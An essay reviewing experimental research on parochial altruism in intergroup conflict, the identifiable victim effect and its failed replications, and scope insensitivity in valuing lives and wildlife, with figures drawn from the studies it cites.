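Part of the disagreement over parochial altruism is about what the term means. *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict* (Böhm, 2016) uses it for people who make sacrifices for insiders while harming outsiders or simply not benefiting them. Researchers who want to be more exact distinguish weak parochialism, which is helping only insiders, from strong parochialism, which also involves harming outsiders and is the only kind that fits the theory about war.

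Many games do not separate helping insiders from harming outsiders. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, each player can keep some money or contribute it to a pool that benefits the player's own group and hurts the other group. A contributor may want to help insiders, hurt outsiders or both. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate”*, separated the two motives by adding a second pool, which benefits insiders just as much but has no effect on outsiders.

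Suppose there are two groups of three, and each player has ten tokens worth $2 each. A token put in the harmless pool pays $1 to every member of the player's group, including the player. A token put in the harmful pool does the same and also takes $1 from each of the three outsiders. Either way, the player loses $1 per token and the other two insiders gain $1 each. Only someone who wants outsiders to lose, or wants insiders to be further ahead of them, has a reason to choose the harmful pool.

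Players mainly showed a wish to help their own group. According to De Dreu and colleagues, more than 20 experiments with this game in the United States, Europe and the Middle East have since produced a similar pattern. People contribute to both pools, but they give less to the harmful one, and the amount they give to it varies more from study to study. When groups played repeatedly, the chance to help insiders without harming outsiders significantly reduced conflict. Some apparent hostility in the older game therefore came from players who had no other way to support their group.

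Groups assembled in a laboratory may have little reason to hate each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Hostility became an important motive when people could express it by refusing to help outsiders, especially when the enmity was strong, but it mattered less when they had to inflict a loss. Many people seem to see a moral difference between withholding a benefit and causing harm, which may restrain them even with rivals.

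Böhm and colleagues tested more directly whether the same individuals are both generous and hostile. Selfishness makes this hard to measure, because someone who keeps everything gives nothing to insiders or outsiders and so looks impartial. The researchers therefore used two sets of choices. The first measured altruism by having participants divide money between themselves and another person, usually a member of their group. The second measured parochialism by having them divide money between an insider and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

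In the German and American samples, people who were more generous with their own money also treated outsiders better relative to insiders, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.62. This is the opposite of what we would expect if altruism and parochialism went together. Among the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia with violent neighbours, the correlation was about zero. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann describe a study by Corr and colleagues that likewise found no link between general prosociality and favouritism towards insiders.

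Both traits still helped to predict conflict. Böhm and colleagues asked 193 fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 to play the game that has only the harmful pool. More altruistic fans contributed more, as did more parochial ones. In a further study, 425 American Democrats and Republicans could use both pools. People who scored 10 points higher on the altruism scale put, on average, about 0.8 more tokens in the harmless pool but only 0.2 more in the harmful one. The analysis explained 21% of the variation in harmless contributions and 4% of the variation in harmful ones, so factors other than these two traits accounted for most of the differences in how much people contributed to harming the rival group.

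The mix of people in these studies also differs from that in the simulations. Tolerant altruists are rare in both of Choi and Bowles's stable states. Across the five studies by Böhm and colleagues, the most common pattern, found in 43% of the 2,156 measurements, was generosity with equal treatment of insiders and outsiders. Strong parochialism appeared in at most about 6%. What people do with small sums of money is a poor guide to what they would do in a war, and some participants were measured more than once. Even so, generous, fairly impartial people are too common to fit a theory in which altruism survives only alongside hostility, unless culture has changed people a great deal.

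### Fear, retaliation and profit

Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, propose that people harm outsiders mainly when they have been harmed or expect to be. In an online experiment with 973 members of natural groups, they varied whether the out-group could threaten the in-group. They also measured how much participants valued insiders and outsiders, and how participants expected each to act. Participants could pay to benefit their group, and could choose to also harm the out-group at no extra cost.

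People who valued their own group more were no more likely to harm the other group. Those who expected an attack tended to strike first, but only when the out-group could hurt them. If they had simply disliked outsiders, they should have been just as willing to harm a group that posed no threat. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that love of one's own group comes with hostility toward others.

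It also differs a little from what Böhm and colleagues found among Democrats and Republicans, where the more altruistic players contributed slightly more to the harmful pool. The two projects measured slightly different things, since Columbus and colleagues looked at how much people valued their own group. The results differ only on whether a small effect exists, and neither suggests that generous people are generally aggressive.

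Other experiments support the role of fear. De Dreu and colleagues describe work by Mifune and others in which members of small groups made pre-emptive strikes more from fear than from spite. They also cite a study in which people who felt more threatened by an out-group were more willing to punish it pre-emptively. Defensive motives can still cause a great deal of harm. If two groups expect to be attacked by each other, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither wants to hurt the other, and each strike confirms the other side's fears.

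Some people attack without provocation. In *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, Cacault and colleagues used a version of the two-pool game in which the out-group was defenceless. Some participants chose to benefit their group at the outsiders' expense even though they could have provided the same benefit without harming anyone. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this choice. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann regard the result as some of the first laboratory evidence of unprovoked parochial altruism, which indicates how little evidence of it researchers had found by then.

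People may also attack for profit. De Dreu and colleagues review contests in which one group can attack another and keep the spoils. Members fund these attacks with their own money, and contribute more after a bonding ritual or when they can punish insiders who don't take part. Attacks also became more intense and successful when any money that players had not invested could be randomly destroyed. The attackers may care about their own group and give the other group too little weight to hold back, without hating it.

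Concern for reputation can also push people to harm outsiders. De Dreu and colleagues cite evidence that people reward insiders who are aggressive towards outsiders and choose these insiders as leaders. An ambitious person might therefore harm outsiders without fearing or disliking them.

The distinction between strong and weak parochialism also matters in research on oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. In experiments that De Dreu and colleagues review, participants who inhaled oxytocin cooperated more with insiders than those who inhaled a placebo, and invested more in joint attacks in one set of contests. Neither result shows that oxytocin makes people hate outsiders, because extra cooperation with insiders is only weak parochialism and the attacks could earn the in-group money. *Intergroup conflict* draws on research in several social vertebrates to argue that bonding through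 oxytocin motivates animals to take part in conflicts between groups. The human findings are best treated as provisional, because De Dreu is an author of some of the main experiments and the review he led describes no preregistered replication of them.

### Hostility depends on the neighbours

If conflict turned people into parochial altruists, both traits should be stronger where fighting is worse. Böhm and colleagues tested this among 111 Nyangatom men. Sixty-one lived near the Kenyan border, where an earlier report had counted nine livestock raids and 15 deaths in 18 months. The other 50 lived several days' walk from neighbouring groups, in an area with no raids or deaths in the same period. In the six months before the experiment, 54% of the border men had taken part in conflict, compared with 16% of the others.

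The men near the border were more altruistic towards other Nyangatom (d = 0.40), but the two groups were almost equally parochial (d = 0.07). Of the 111 men, 100 favoured insiders without being strongly parochial, even though the outsider in the experiment came from a specific hostile group. The men were not randomly assigned to these areas, so something other than conflict may explain the difference in altruism. The men in the interior may also have seen the hostile group as just as much of an enemy as the men near the border did.

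Böhm and colleagues studied 236 Americans using five pairs of groups, including Democrats and Republicans, Christians and Muslims, and meat-eaters and people who don't eat meat. They compared each person's behaviour in the context of the pair that person thought was most in conflict and the pair they thought was least in conflict. People were slightly more parochial where they saw more conflict (d = 0.14), but no more altruistic. Choi and Bowles's model can't represent this difference, because its people are either hostile to all other groups or to none.

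War does not always increase generosity to insiders either. For *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, Silva and Mace ran field experiments in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann report that donations to the other side's institutions and to neutral ones fell during the violence. Donations to people's own side also fell, although a simple theory of wartime solidarity would predict a rise.

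Long-term relations between groups may matter more than a single outbreak of violence. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, note that populations differ reliably in how much they favour family, friends and community members over strangers. A field study looked for reasons for such differences in two rural Colombian communities where Afrocolombian people live alongside the Indigenous Emberá. One community is on the boundary between the two groups' areas, while Afrocolombians predominate in the other. People in the two communities also perceived the wealth gap between the groups differently.

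The researchers tried to include nearly everyone in each community. They mapped who was friends with whom and who shared food and money, then used economic games in which people could give to particular neighbours, take from them or pay to reduce their earnings. These games are closer to ordinary life than a game with an anonymous outsider, since people may dislike a group but still help a neighbour who belongs to it. The researchers also spent several months observing and interviewing residents.

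The researchers concluded that perceived inequality affects how much parochial altruism people express. With only two communities, it is hard to separate the effect of inequality from that of other differences between them, such as the size of each group. The study is better evidence that parochial altruism varies between neighbouring populations than that inequality causes the variation.

Trade can reduce hostility between groups. Saumitra Jha found that towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other places, although they were more ethnically mixed. Jha argues that this was because both communities had profited from trade and built lasting institutions to protect it. In Choi and Bowles's terms, tolerance brought large gains, and these institutions helped preserve them.

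## One identified victim against many anonymous ones

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling compared two appeals for help. He predicted that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many people will mail small donations. But if Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, and slightly more patients will die as a result, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". Researchers call this the identifiable victim effect, in which people give more help to a specific, identified victim than to anonymous or statistical ones. If the effect is real, a donor can care more about one of two strangers with the same nationality and need just because the donor knows who that stranger is.

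The usual example is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987. Her family received more than $700,000. The money arrived in the months after she was safe, according to *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), although researchers often describe it as money for the rescue. The case shows that people will give to a famous child, but not that they will pay more to save a known life than an unknown one.

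### Four possible explanations

Schelling's girl differs from the future hospital patients in several ways, and Jenni and Loewenstein tested four of these differences. She is vivid, because we know some details about her. Her death is certain without help, while the patients' deaths are a matter of probability. She is already ill, which may make people feel more responsible than they would for a harm that hasn't happened yet. She is one victim out of one, so saving her solves the whole problem, while the patients are a tiny fraction of the state's population.

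In their first study, 127 people judged pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one of these ways. Most rated each scenario separately, but 41 compared the two directly, which showed whether people would keep a preference once they could see what it was based on.

Describing the victim vividly made no difference. One scenario involved an anonymous person hurt in a road accident, and the other a young secretary who had been driving to see her parents for the weekend. Eight people rated the secretary's rescue as more important, 13 favoured the anonymous person, and 64 rated them equally. People also didn't favour victims who had already been harmed, and if anything preferred prevention. They did rate certain deaths higher than probable ones (26 people against 6), but this preference almost disappeared when they compared the two directly (11 against 8).

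Only the proportion of at-risk people saved had a consistent effect. In one scenario, a road safety programme would save 25 lives a year, either all 25 of the people who die at one highway interchange or 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. When the two versions were rated separately, 44 people rated the interchange higher and 13 the national programme. In a direct comparison, 21 people favoured the interchange and 3 the national programme. In a second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport and new scenarios, proportion was again the only factor with an effect, though it fell just short of statistical significance. Adding a photograph of the victim didn't help.

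Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the identifiable victim effect might just be a preference for saving a large share of some group. They were uneasy about basing policy on this preference, because the choice of group is often arbitrary. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population causes as many deaths as one that kills a tenth of everybody. They also noted a weakness in their scenarios, which is that a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may sound more effective. Participants in these studies didn't have to give anything up, so the results concern what people judge to be important, which may differ from what moves them to help.

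### Choosing a victim without describing them

Identifying someone usually reveals something about them. Even a first name hints at sex, age and ethnicity, and donors may like or dislike what they learn. Deshpande and Spears found that in India, identifying recipients reduced donations to those from lower castes. In an experiment by Tehila Kogut, identification reduced help for people whom donors could blame for their own misfortune. Comparing a named child with a statistic therefore mixes the effect of knowing that there is a particular victim with the effect of whatever the donor learns about that victim.

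Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more when the victim has already been determined, even if they know nothing about the person. In their laboratory version of the dictator game, students received $10 in tokens, and then half of them lost the money in a draw. Each student who had kept the $10 could give some of it to one of the losers, known only by a number. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Those who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for those who hadn't (a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations). About the same share in each condition gave nothing, so the difference came from how much the others gave.

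Small and Loewenstein then tested the idea on 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh. Each earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four families on a waiting list. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the house, and in the other, it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

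This is the cleanest evidence that identification matters in itself, but there isn't much of it. The laboratory study had fewer than 80 givers, and the field study's result was right at the usual threshold for significance. The large recent replications used names and photographs instead, so they don't test this version of the effect directly.

### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known experiments in this literature are the four in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), which examined what happens when people learn about the bias. Someone who realises that they favour identified victims could become consistent by giving more to anonymous victims or less to identified ones.

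The procedure was much the same each time. A researcher approached people on or around a university campus in Pennsylvania and paid them five one-dollar bills to complete a survey about technology. Participants then received a letter asking them to give any part of the $5 to Save the Children, and they returned the letter in a sealed envelope with whatever they chose to give. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali who was at risk of starvation, and stated that the money would go to her. Others gave figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi and the 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food immediately.

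In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Study 3 had 159 participants and no lesson, and a third group saw Rokia's story and the statistics together. In Study 4, 165 people first answered either arithmetic questions, such as how far an object travels in 360 seconds, or questions about their feelings, such as how they reacted to the word "baby".

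| Study and condition | Average gift to Rokia | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Study 1, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Study 3, one appeal only | $2.38 | $1.14 |
| Study 3, Rokia and statistics together | $1.43 | – |
| Study 4, after questions about feelings | $2.34 | about $1.50 |
| Study 4, after arithmetic | $1.19 | about $1.50 |

Without any intervention, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as they gave after reading the statistics. The lesson halved gifts to her but barely changed gifts from people who read the statistics. People who saw the statistics next to her story gave 40% less than those who saw the story alone. People who did arithmetic also gave less to Rokia, but arithmetic made no difference to gifts after the statistics.

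Small and colleagues concluded that deliberation weakens existing sympathy but doesn't create sympathy where there was none. People became more consistent, but only by giving less. The researchers suspected, however, that deliberation could make people more generous toward victims who initially arouse little sympathy, such as foreigners.

Participants might also have taken the lesson as a hint to give Rokia less. To test this, all 99 participants in Study 2 read the lesson, but half read that people give more to identified victims and the other half that people give less to statistical ones. Average gifts were between $1.00 and $1.43 in every condition, with no significant differences. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because with about 25 people per condition the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of the wording, and because everyone read the lesson, there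 was no baseline. Study 4 also had no neutral condition, so the arithmetic may have reduced gifts to Rokia, or the questions about feelings may have raised them.

The evidence on emotion is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. In Study 1, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But feelings were more closely correlated with giving among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). Perhaps people rely more on their sympathy when they read about one child, rather than feeling more of it. However, each correlation comes from only about 30 people, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

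The main result comes from groups of the same size. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $1.66 more than people who read the statistics. That difference is large, at nearly 0.9 standard deviations, but statistically significant results from studies this small tend to overstate the true effect.

### One child or eight

Rokia is identified and alone, unlike the millions in Malawi. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested the effects of these two differences separately in 2005. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) describes the key experiment in detail. A little over a hundred students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read about either one sick child or a group of eight who would die without an expensive drug. Some students saw names, ages and photographs, and others did not.

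Identification raised the amount that students said they would give to a single child, but not the amount for the group of eight. A single identified child also caused more distress. Kogut and Ritov argued that people see one person as a coherent whole and engage with that person emotionally, while a group is more abstract even when every member has a face. In a related experiment, where people could give to the single child, the group or both, they gave similar amounts to each. The advantage of the single child therefore seems to depend on people not seeing the alternative. (Researchers have also studied how compassion changes as the number of victims keeps rising.)

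If this is right, the formula w × N^b needs an exception. Identification would give a single victim a bonus that disappears when a second victim is added, rather than raising w for every victim the donor knows about.

People may also have favored a single identified victim only when that victim belonged to their own group. In experiments published in 2007, Kogut and Ritov varied whether the victims had Israeli names or foreign ones, such as Indian or Argentinian. People were more willing to help a single identified victim than a group when the victim was a compatriot, but not when the victim was a foreigner. Culture may matter too. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found the preference for a single victim among Western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, whose culture is more collectivist. These results made the identifiable victim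 effect look more like a fairly specific reaction to one member of one's own group than a general feature of human concern.

### The effect shrinks

In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Hugh Feeley published a meta-analysis of 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. The average correlation between identification and giving was 0.05, equivalent to a d of about 0.10, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero. For a single identified victim the correlation was 0.10 (d of about 0.20). For identified groups it was slightly negative, which fits Kogut and Ritov's claim that identification increases giving only for individuals. The effect was clearest for photographed children in poverty. Even so, it was much smaller than the experiments with Rokia had suggested.

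Lee and Feeley's average may understate the effect, because it includes conditions in which nobody expected people to favour the identified victim. For example, they counted the comparisons both with and without the lesson from Small and colleagues' first study. They also included victims whom donors could blame. This makes the average a poor estimate of what a charity could achieve with a well-chosen photograph. The figure for single victims is fairer, though it also mixes favourable and unfavourable cases.

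Publication bias is a more serious problem. Lee and Feeley plotted the results against their precision and saw little sign of it. But the three studies in their data with the most statistical power had found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 participants, had a correlation of 0.004. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) reanalysed the same data with methods that allow for unpublished null results. It found moderate evidence of publication bias, and an average correlation of 0.002 after correcting for it. The data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. The corrected average combines several statistical models, including some in which the effect is exactly zero, so it looks more precise than it is. Still, both the corrected average and the large studies suggest little or no effect.

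Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no support for the effect. Identification explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, with an upper confidence limit of 0.3%, according to the result quoted in FORRT's replication database (entry for *Sympathy and callousness*). Even that upper limit corresponds to a d of about 0.11, roughly an eighth of the original difference. This also weakens the finding about deliberation, because a lesson can't reduce extra giving to the identified child if there was none in the first place.

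Majumder and colleagues tried to replicate Kogut and Ritov's experiment. They recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions, and used slightly distorted versions of the original photographs. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and stated how much they would give. The average was around $3 in every condition. Donations didn't differ significantly by whether the child was identified, whether there was one child or eight, or the combination of the two. Participants didn't feel more distress or sympathy for the single identified child either. The experiment was large enough to detect effects much smaller than the one Kogut and Ritov reported.

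Other null results came from researchers who had designed their own appeals. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no significant difference in donations, volunteering or support for policies. Different appeals, or donors with different motives, might have produced the effect, according to the paper.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. In the first, participants considered a hypothetical donation towards Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Those who saw a photograph of one of the children, a girl, offered $64 on average, compared with $73 among those who saw no photograph, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then made the appeal more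 personal by naming the girl Laura and explaining that her parents could barely pay for food and rent, and later by asking people to form a mental image of her. Participants who saw these appeals reported stronger feelings but did not offer more money. In a study about childhood cancer, a letter from the parents of a child who had died moved people more than a description of a hospital's work but drew smaller offers.

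The results of Moche and colleagues fit poorly with the theory that seeing a victim's face increases donations by arousing emotion. The face did arouse emotion, but the extra feeling was apparently too weak or too irrelevant to change what people gave. Feelings can affect donations, though, because people offered more when they had to rate their feelings before deciding. Moche and colleagues also cite earlier work in which encouraging people to deliberate lowered giving to a single identified victim and did not raise giving to many. Small and colleagues reported the same pattern, so this asymmetry may survive in some settings even though the Rokia result did not.

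### Imaginary money and online volunteers

A defender of the original findings can reply that the replications didn't match the original study closely enough. Small and colleagues' participants had five real dollars and a letter from a real charity, while participants in the replications only imagined donating. If people offer a fairly large sum of imaginary money whatever the appeal, the replications could have missed a difference that appears when people have to give up real money.

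The reply works better for the Rokia experiment than for Kogut and Ritov's. The experiment that Majumder and colleagues repeated also asked about hypothetical contributions, so hypothetical money can't explain why the replication failed. (Kogut and Ritov did report a similar result with real money in another study.) But the original students could name any sum, while the Americans had to choose an amount between $0 and $5. Many chose the maximum, including about 36% of those who read about identified American children, and such a ceiling can hide differences between conditions.

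But the method was sensitive enough to detect a small bias in the same experiment, even with online volunteers and imaginary money. Majumder and colleagues gave some of the identified children American names and nationality, and others Russian ones. Participants offered less to the Russian children, with a d of 0.24. That is about the expected size, since Romano and colleagues found a d of 0.22 for favouring compatriots in the prisoner's dilemma. The bias was the same for one child as for eight, so Kogut and Ritov's finding about single insiders did not replicate either.

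The passage of time may also explain the different result. Majumder and colleagues collected their data in 2019, at least 14 years after the original study, and by then many people who take online surveys may have read about the effect or seen a similar appeal. If learning about the bias removes it, as Small and colleagues reported, these people would no longer show it. But this explanation defends one finding by relying on another from the same set of small studies.

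Studies with real donations are a better test of the effect, and they give it only limited support. In Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, these studies had an average correlation of 0.08, or a d of about 0.16, before any correction for publication bias. This did not differ significantly from the result for studies with hypothetical money. More recently, René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reviewed which findings about charitable giving hold up when other researchers test them. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that they concluded the identifiable victim effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report. Some other fundraising methods did hold up, including asking people face to face and matching their donations.

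Field experiments have limits too, because people who get a charity's appeal may already support it, and many will hardly look at the photograph. FORRT's database lists only one replication of the Rokia study, so it seems nobody has yet repeated the original procedure, with cash in hand and a sealed envelope, on a thousand or more people. Such a study could still find a small advantage for a single child in need, but one as large as in 2006 now looks very unlikely.

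This doesn't make people's generosity any more rational. Majumder and colleagues point out that people who offer the same amount for one victim as for many are still ignoring how many would benefit. Participants in their experiment read that the drug would cost $500,000, whether for one child or eight, and offered about $3 either way.

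## Why larger numbers of victims add little to concern

People who offer about $3 whether a drug would save one child or eight might respond to a bigger difference in numbers. Economists have tested differences of a hundredfold and more, usually by asking what people would pay to protect wildlife or reduce a risk. The results are easiest to compare using b, the sensitivity to numbers in the formula w × N^b. If value rose in proportion to the number helped, b would be 1.

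### Birds and drinking water

The survival of wild birds has no market price, so economists often estimate its value through contingent valuation, a survey method in which they describe a public benefit and ask people how much they would pay for it. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Exxon expected officials to use such a survey to claim damages, so it hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to examine the method. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon had no influence on what they studied or how.

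Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people in two shopping malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating waterfowl die. Some read that this would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups, each with more than 280 people, offered averages of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in every group, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

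The averages that Desvousges and colleagues reported imply that b is about 0.02, though they did not estimate it themselves. The number of birds rose 100-fold while the average amount people would pay rose 1.1-fold, so b = ln(1.1) / ln(100). At that value, the number of birds would have to rise about a quadrillion-fold to double what people would pay. Individual answers varied a lot, but the standard deviations suggest a 95% confidence interval for b of only about −0.05 to 0.10.

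A survey about drinking water found more sensitivity to scope. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, describe 1985 interviews with 237 residents of Herrin, Illinois, a town of about 10,000 people. The chlorine that disinfects tap water also produces trihalomethanes, chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 or 30 years later. Residents said how much more they would pay in water bills each year for a filter that removed some of these chemicals. Group A valued three small reductions in risk, and group B valued three larger ones.

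| | Smallest reduction | Middle reduction | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: yearly deaths avoided per 100,000 people | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Group A: average payment | $3.78 | $11.37 | $23.73 |
| Group B: yearly deaths avoided per 100,000 people | 2.43 | 4.43 | 8.93 |
| Group B: average payment | $15.23 | $26.25 | $44.27 |
| b implied by comparing A with B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

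The bottom row is calculated from Carson and Mitchell's averages and does not appear in their paper. In the first column, the benefit rises about 61-fold and the payment fourfold, so b is about 0.34. The published figures don't support the 600-fold rise given in some accounts of this survey, which would make b only 0.22. Carson and Mitchell fitted curves to all six averages and got exponents between 0.36 and 0.63, depending on how they handled outlying answers and whether they allowed for a reduction's position in the set of three.

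In a town the size of Herrin, the smallest reduction would prevent about one death in 250 years, and the smallest reduction in group B would prevent about one every four years. Residents drank the water, so their answers partly reflect concern for their own safety. But in focus groups before the survey, people valued a filter for the whole town more than devices for their own taps, because they liked knowing it would protect their neighbours too.

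In the table, group A offered $23.73 to avoid 1.33 deaths, while group B offered $15.23 to avoid 2.43. The reduction of 1.33 was the largest of the three that group A saw, and 2.43 was the smallest of the three that group B saw. Within each group, offers rose more steeply with the number of deaths avoided than the comparison between groups suggests. Measured from the smallest reduction to the largest, b was about 0.52 in group A and 0.82 in group B.

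Carson and Mitchell attribute this to strategy. The town could install only one filter, so residents who wanted the best one had a reason to exaggerate its value to them. But the same pattern would appear if people had only a vague idea of what each reduction was worth, so they ranked the three options and spaced out their answers.

### The dispute over what people are paying for

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues offered two explanations for results like the bird survey's. Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued that a question about thousands of birds brings to mind an image of one, exhausted and soaked in oil. They argued that people's offers reflect how much this image upsets them, and the image is the same however many birds the question mentions. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a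 worthy cause. A modest contribution may provide that feeling whether the cause is large or small. If either explanation is right, the $80 is not really a price for 2,000 birds, and a court would be unwise to base damages on it.

Carson and Mitchell (1995) argue in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys* that poorly designed surveys can make people look insensitive to scale when they are not. They also report their own test, in which they rejected the hypothesis of complete insensitivity. They later added that most of the troubling results come from surveys that explain the policy briefly and give the risk as a bare number, often over the telephone.

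In Carson and Mitchell's own half-hour interviews, interviewers showed residents a "risk ladder", a chart that compared the risk from the water with more familiar risks and expressed each in cigarettes smoked. A reduction of 2.43 deaths per 100,000 was like smoking 11 cigarettes in a lifetime instead of 65. Carson and Mitchell also cite an experiment by Corso, Hammitt and Graham that compared three visual aids. With one aid, people offered to pay about the same for large and small reductions in risk. With another, they were somewhat sensitive to the size of the reduction, and with the third, their offers rose almost in proportion to it.

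The bird survey had a problem of this kind. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that its questionnaires also described the deaths as a share of the bird population: much less than 1%, less than 1%, and about 2%. A respondent who focused on the percentages would have seen three very small harms. Both camps also had sponsors with an interest in the method. Exxon faced a claim for damages, and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which helped fund the water study, has to justify the cost of its drinking-water standards.

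Even a small difference can show that people respond to scale, and Carson and Mitchell themselves ask whether the differences in their results are large enough. In standard economic theory, payments for small reductions in risk should be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction, provided the sums are small compared with income. Economists often check this by calculating the value of a statistical life, which is the total that people would pay for a change expected to prevent one death. This value should stay roughly constant if payments are nearly proportional, but in one of Carson and Mitchell's models it falls from about $3.5 million for the smallest reduction to $113,000 for the largest.

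A life is therefore worth about 31 times as much when the filter removes a tiny risk as when it removes a larger one. Carson and Mitchell accept this and conclude that, for the same number of lives saved, cutting very small risks for many people brings larger benefits than cutting large risks for a few. A simpler interpretation is that the amounts people offered didn't rise in proportion to the size of the risk removed. Few residents wanted to pay for the smallest reduction, and 87% of group A offered nothing for it.

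Limited income explains some of this insensitivity. Someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to pay $8,000 to save 200,000. But limited income can't explain why the average rose by only $8, and the sums in the water survey were too small for income to matter much.

Economists have since turned to stricter tests. In one, the adding-up test, the amount people would pay for a whole package should equal what they would pay for one part plus what they would then pay for the rest. Desvousges, Mathews and Train published such a test in 2015. Whitehead (2024) admits a mistake in his criticism of it but maintains that his conclusions hold. The argument has lasted more than 30 years. The evidence rules out complete insensitivity as a general law, but a fully proportional response is also rare, even in surveys that explain the numbers very carefully.

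### Saving the same number from a larger disaster

In the bird and water surveys, people's valuations barely changed with the number saved. Psychophysical numbing is a related tendency to value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are at risk, much as one more candle is noticeable in a dark room but not in a bright one.

Suppose the badness of a disaster grows with the square root of the number of deaths, so that b = 0.5. Saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 who would otherwise die then reduces the badness from √11,000 to √6,500, a difference of about 24. Saving 4,500 out of 250,000 reduces it from √250,000 to √245,500, a difference of about 4.5. Saving the same number of people therefore seems more than five times as valuable in the smaller disaster.

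Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this in three studies. In the first, 54 students imagined they were officials of a small developing country choosing which programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Students compared each of these with programmes to create jobs or improve roads at home, but not with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6. On average they slightly preferred the small-camp programme to the domestic ones (0.45), and slightly preferred the domestic ones to the large-camp programme (−0.20).

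When the researchers then asked directly, 44% of students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one. Only one student mentioned that a limited supply of water might start a riot in a crowded camp, and only seven mentioned that the people saved might catch the disease again. Either could be a good reason to choose the smaller camp, but some of the seven used reinfection as an argument for the larger one.

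In the second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated it 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. In some scenarios the equipment had only a 60% chance of working, and this lowered the average rating by just a third of a point. The size of the camp therefore mattered several times more than a 40% chance that the plane would save nobody. (These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save many more lives in the small camps.)

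In the third study, students imagined running a charitable foundation and decided how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% set the same requirement for every disease, and their median was only 100 lives.

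Replications have had mixed results. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies with a total of 4,799 British and American participants. The result with the purification plane replicated twice, once at about its original strength and once at less than half. The result with the 4,500 refugees failed to replicate in three attempts, and each time participants significantly preferred to help in the larger camp.

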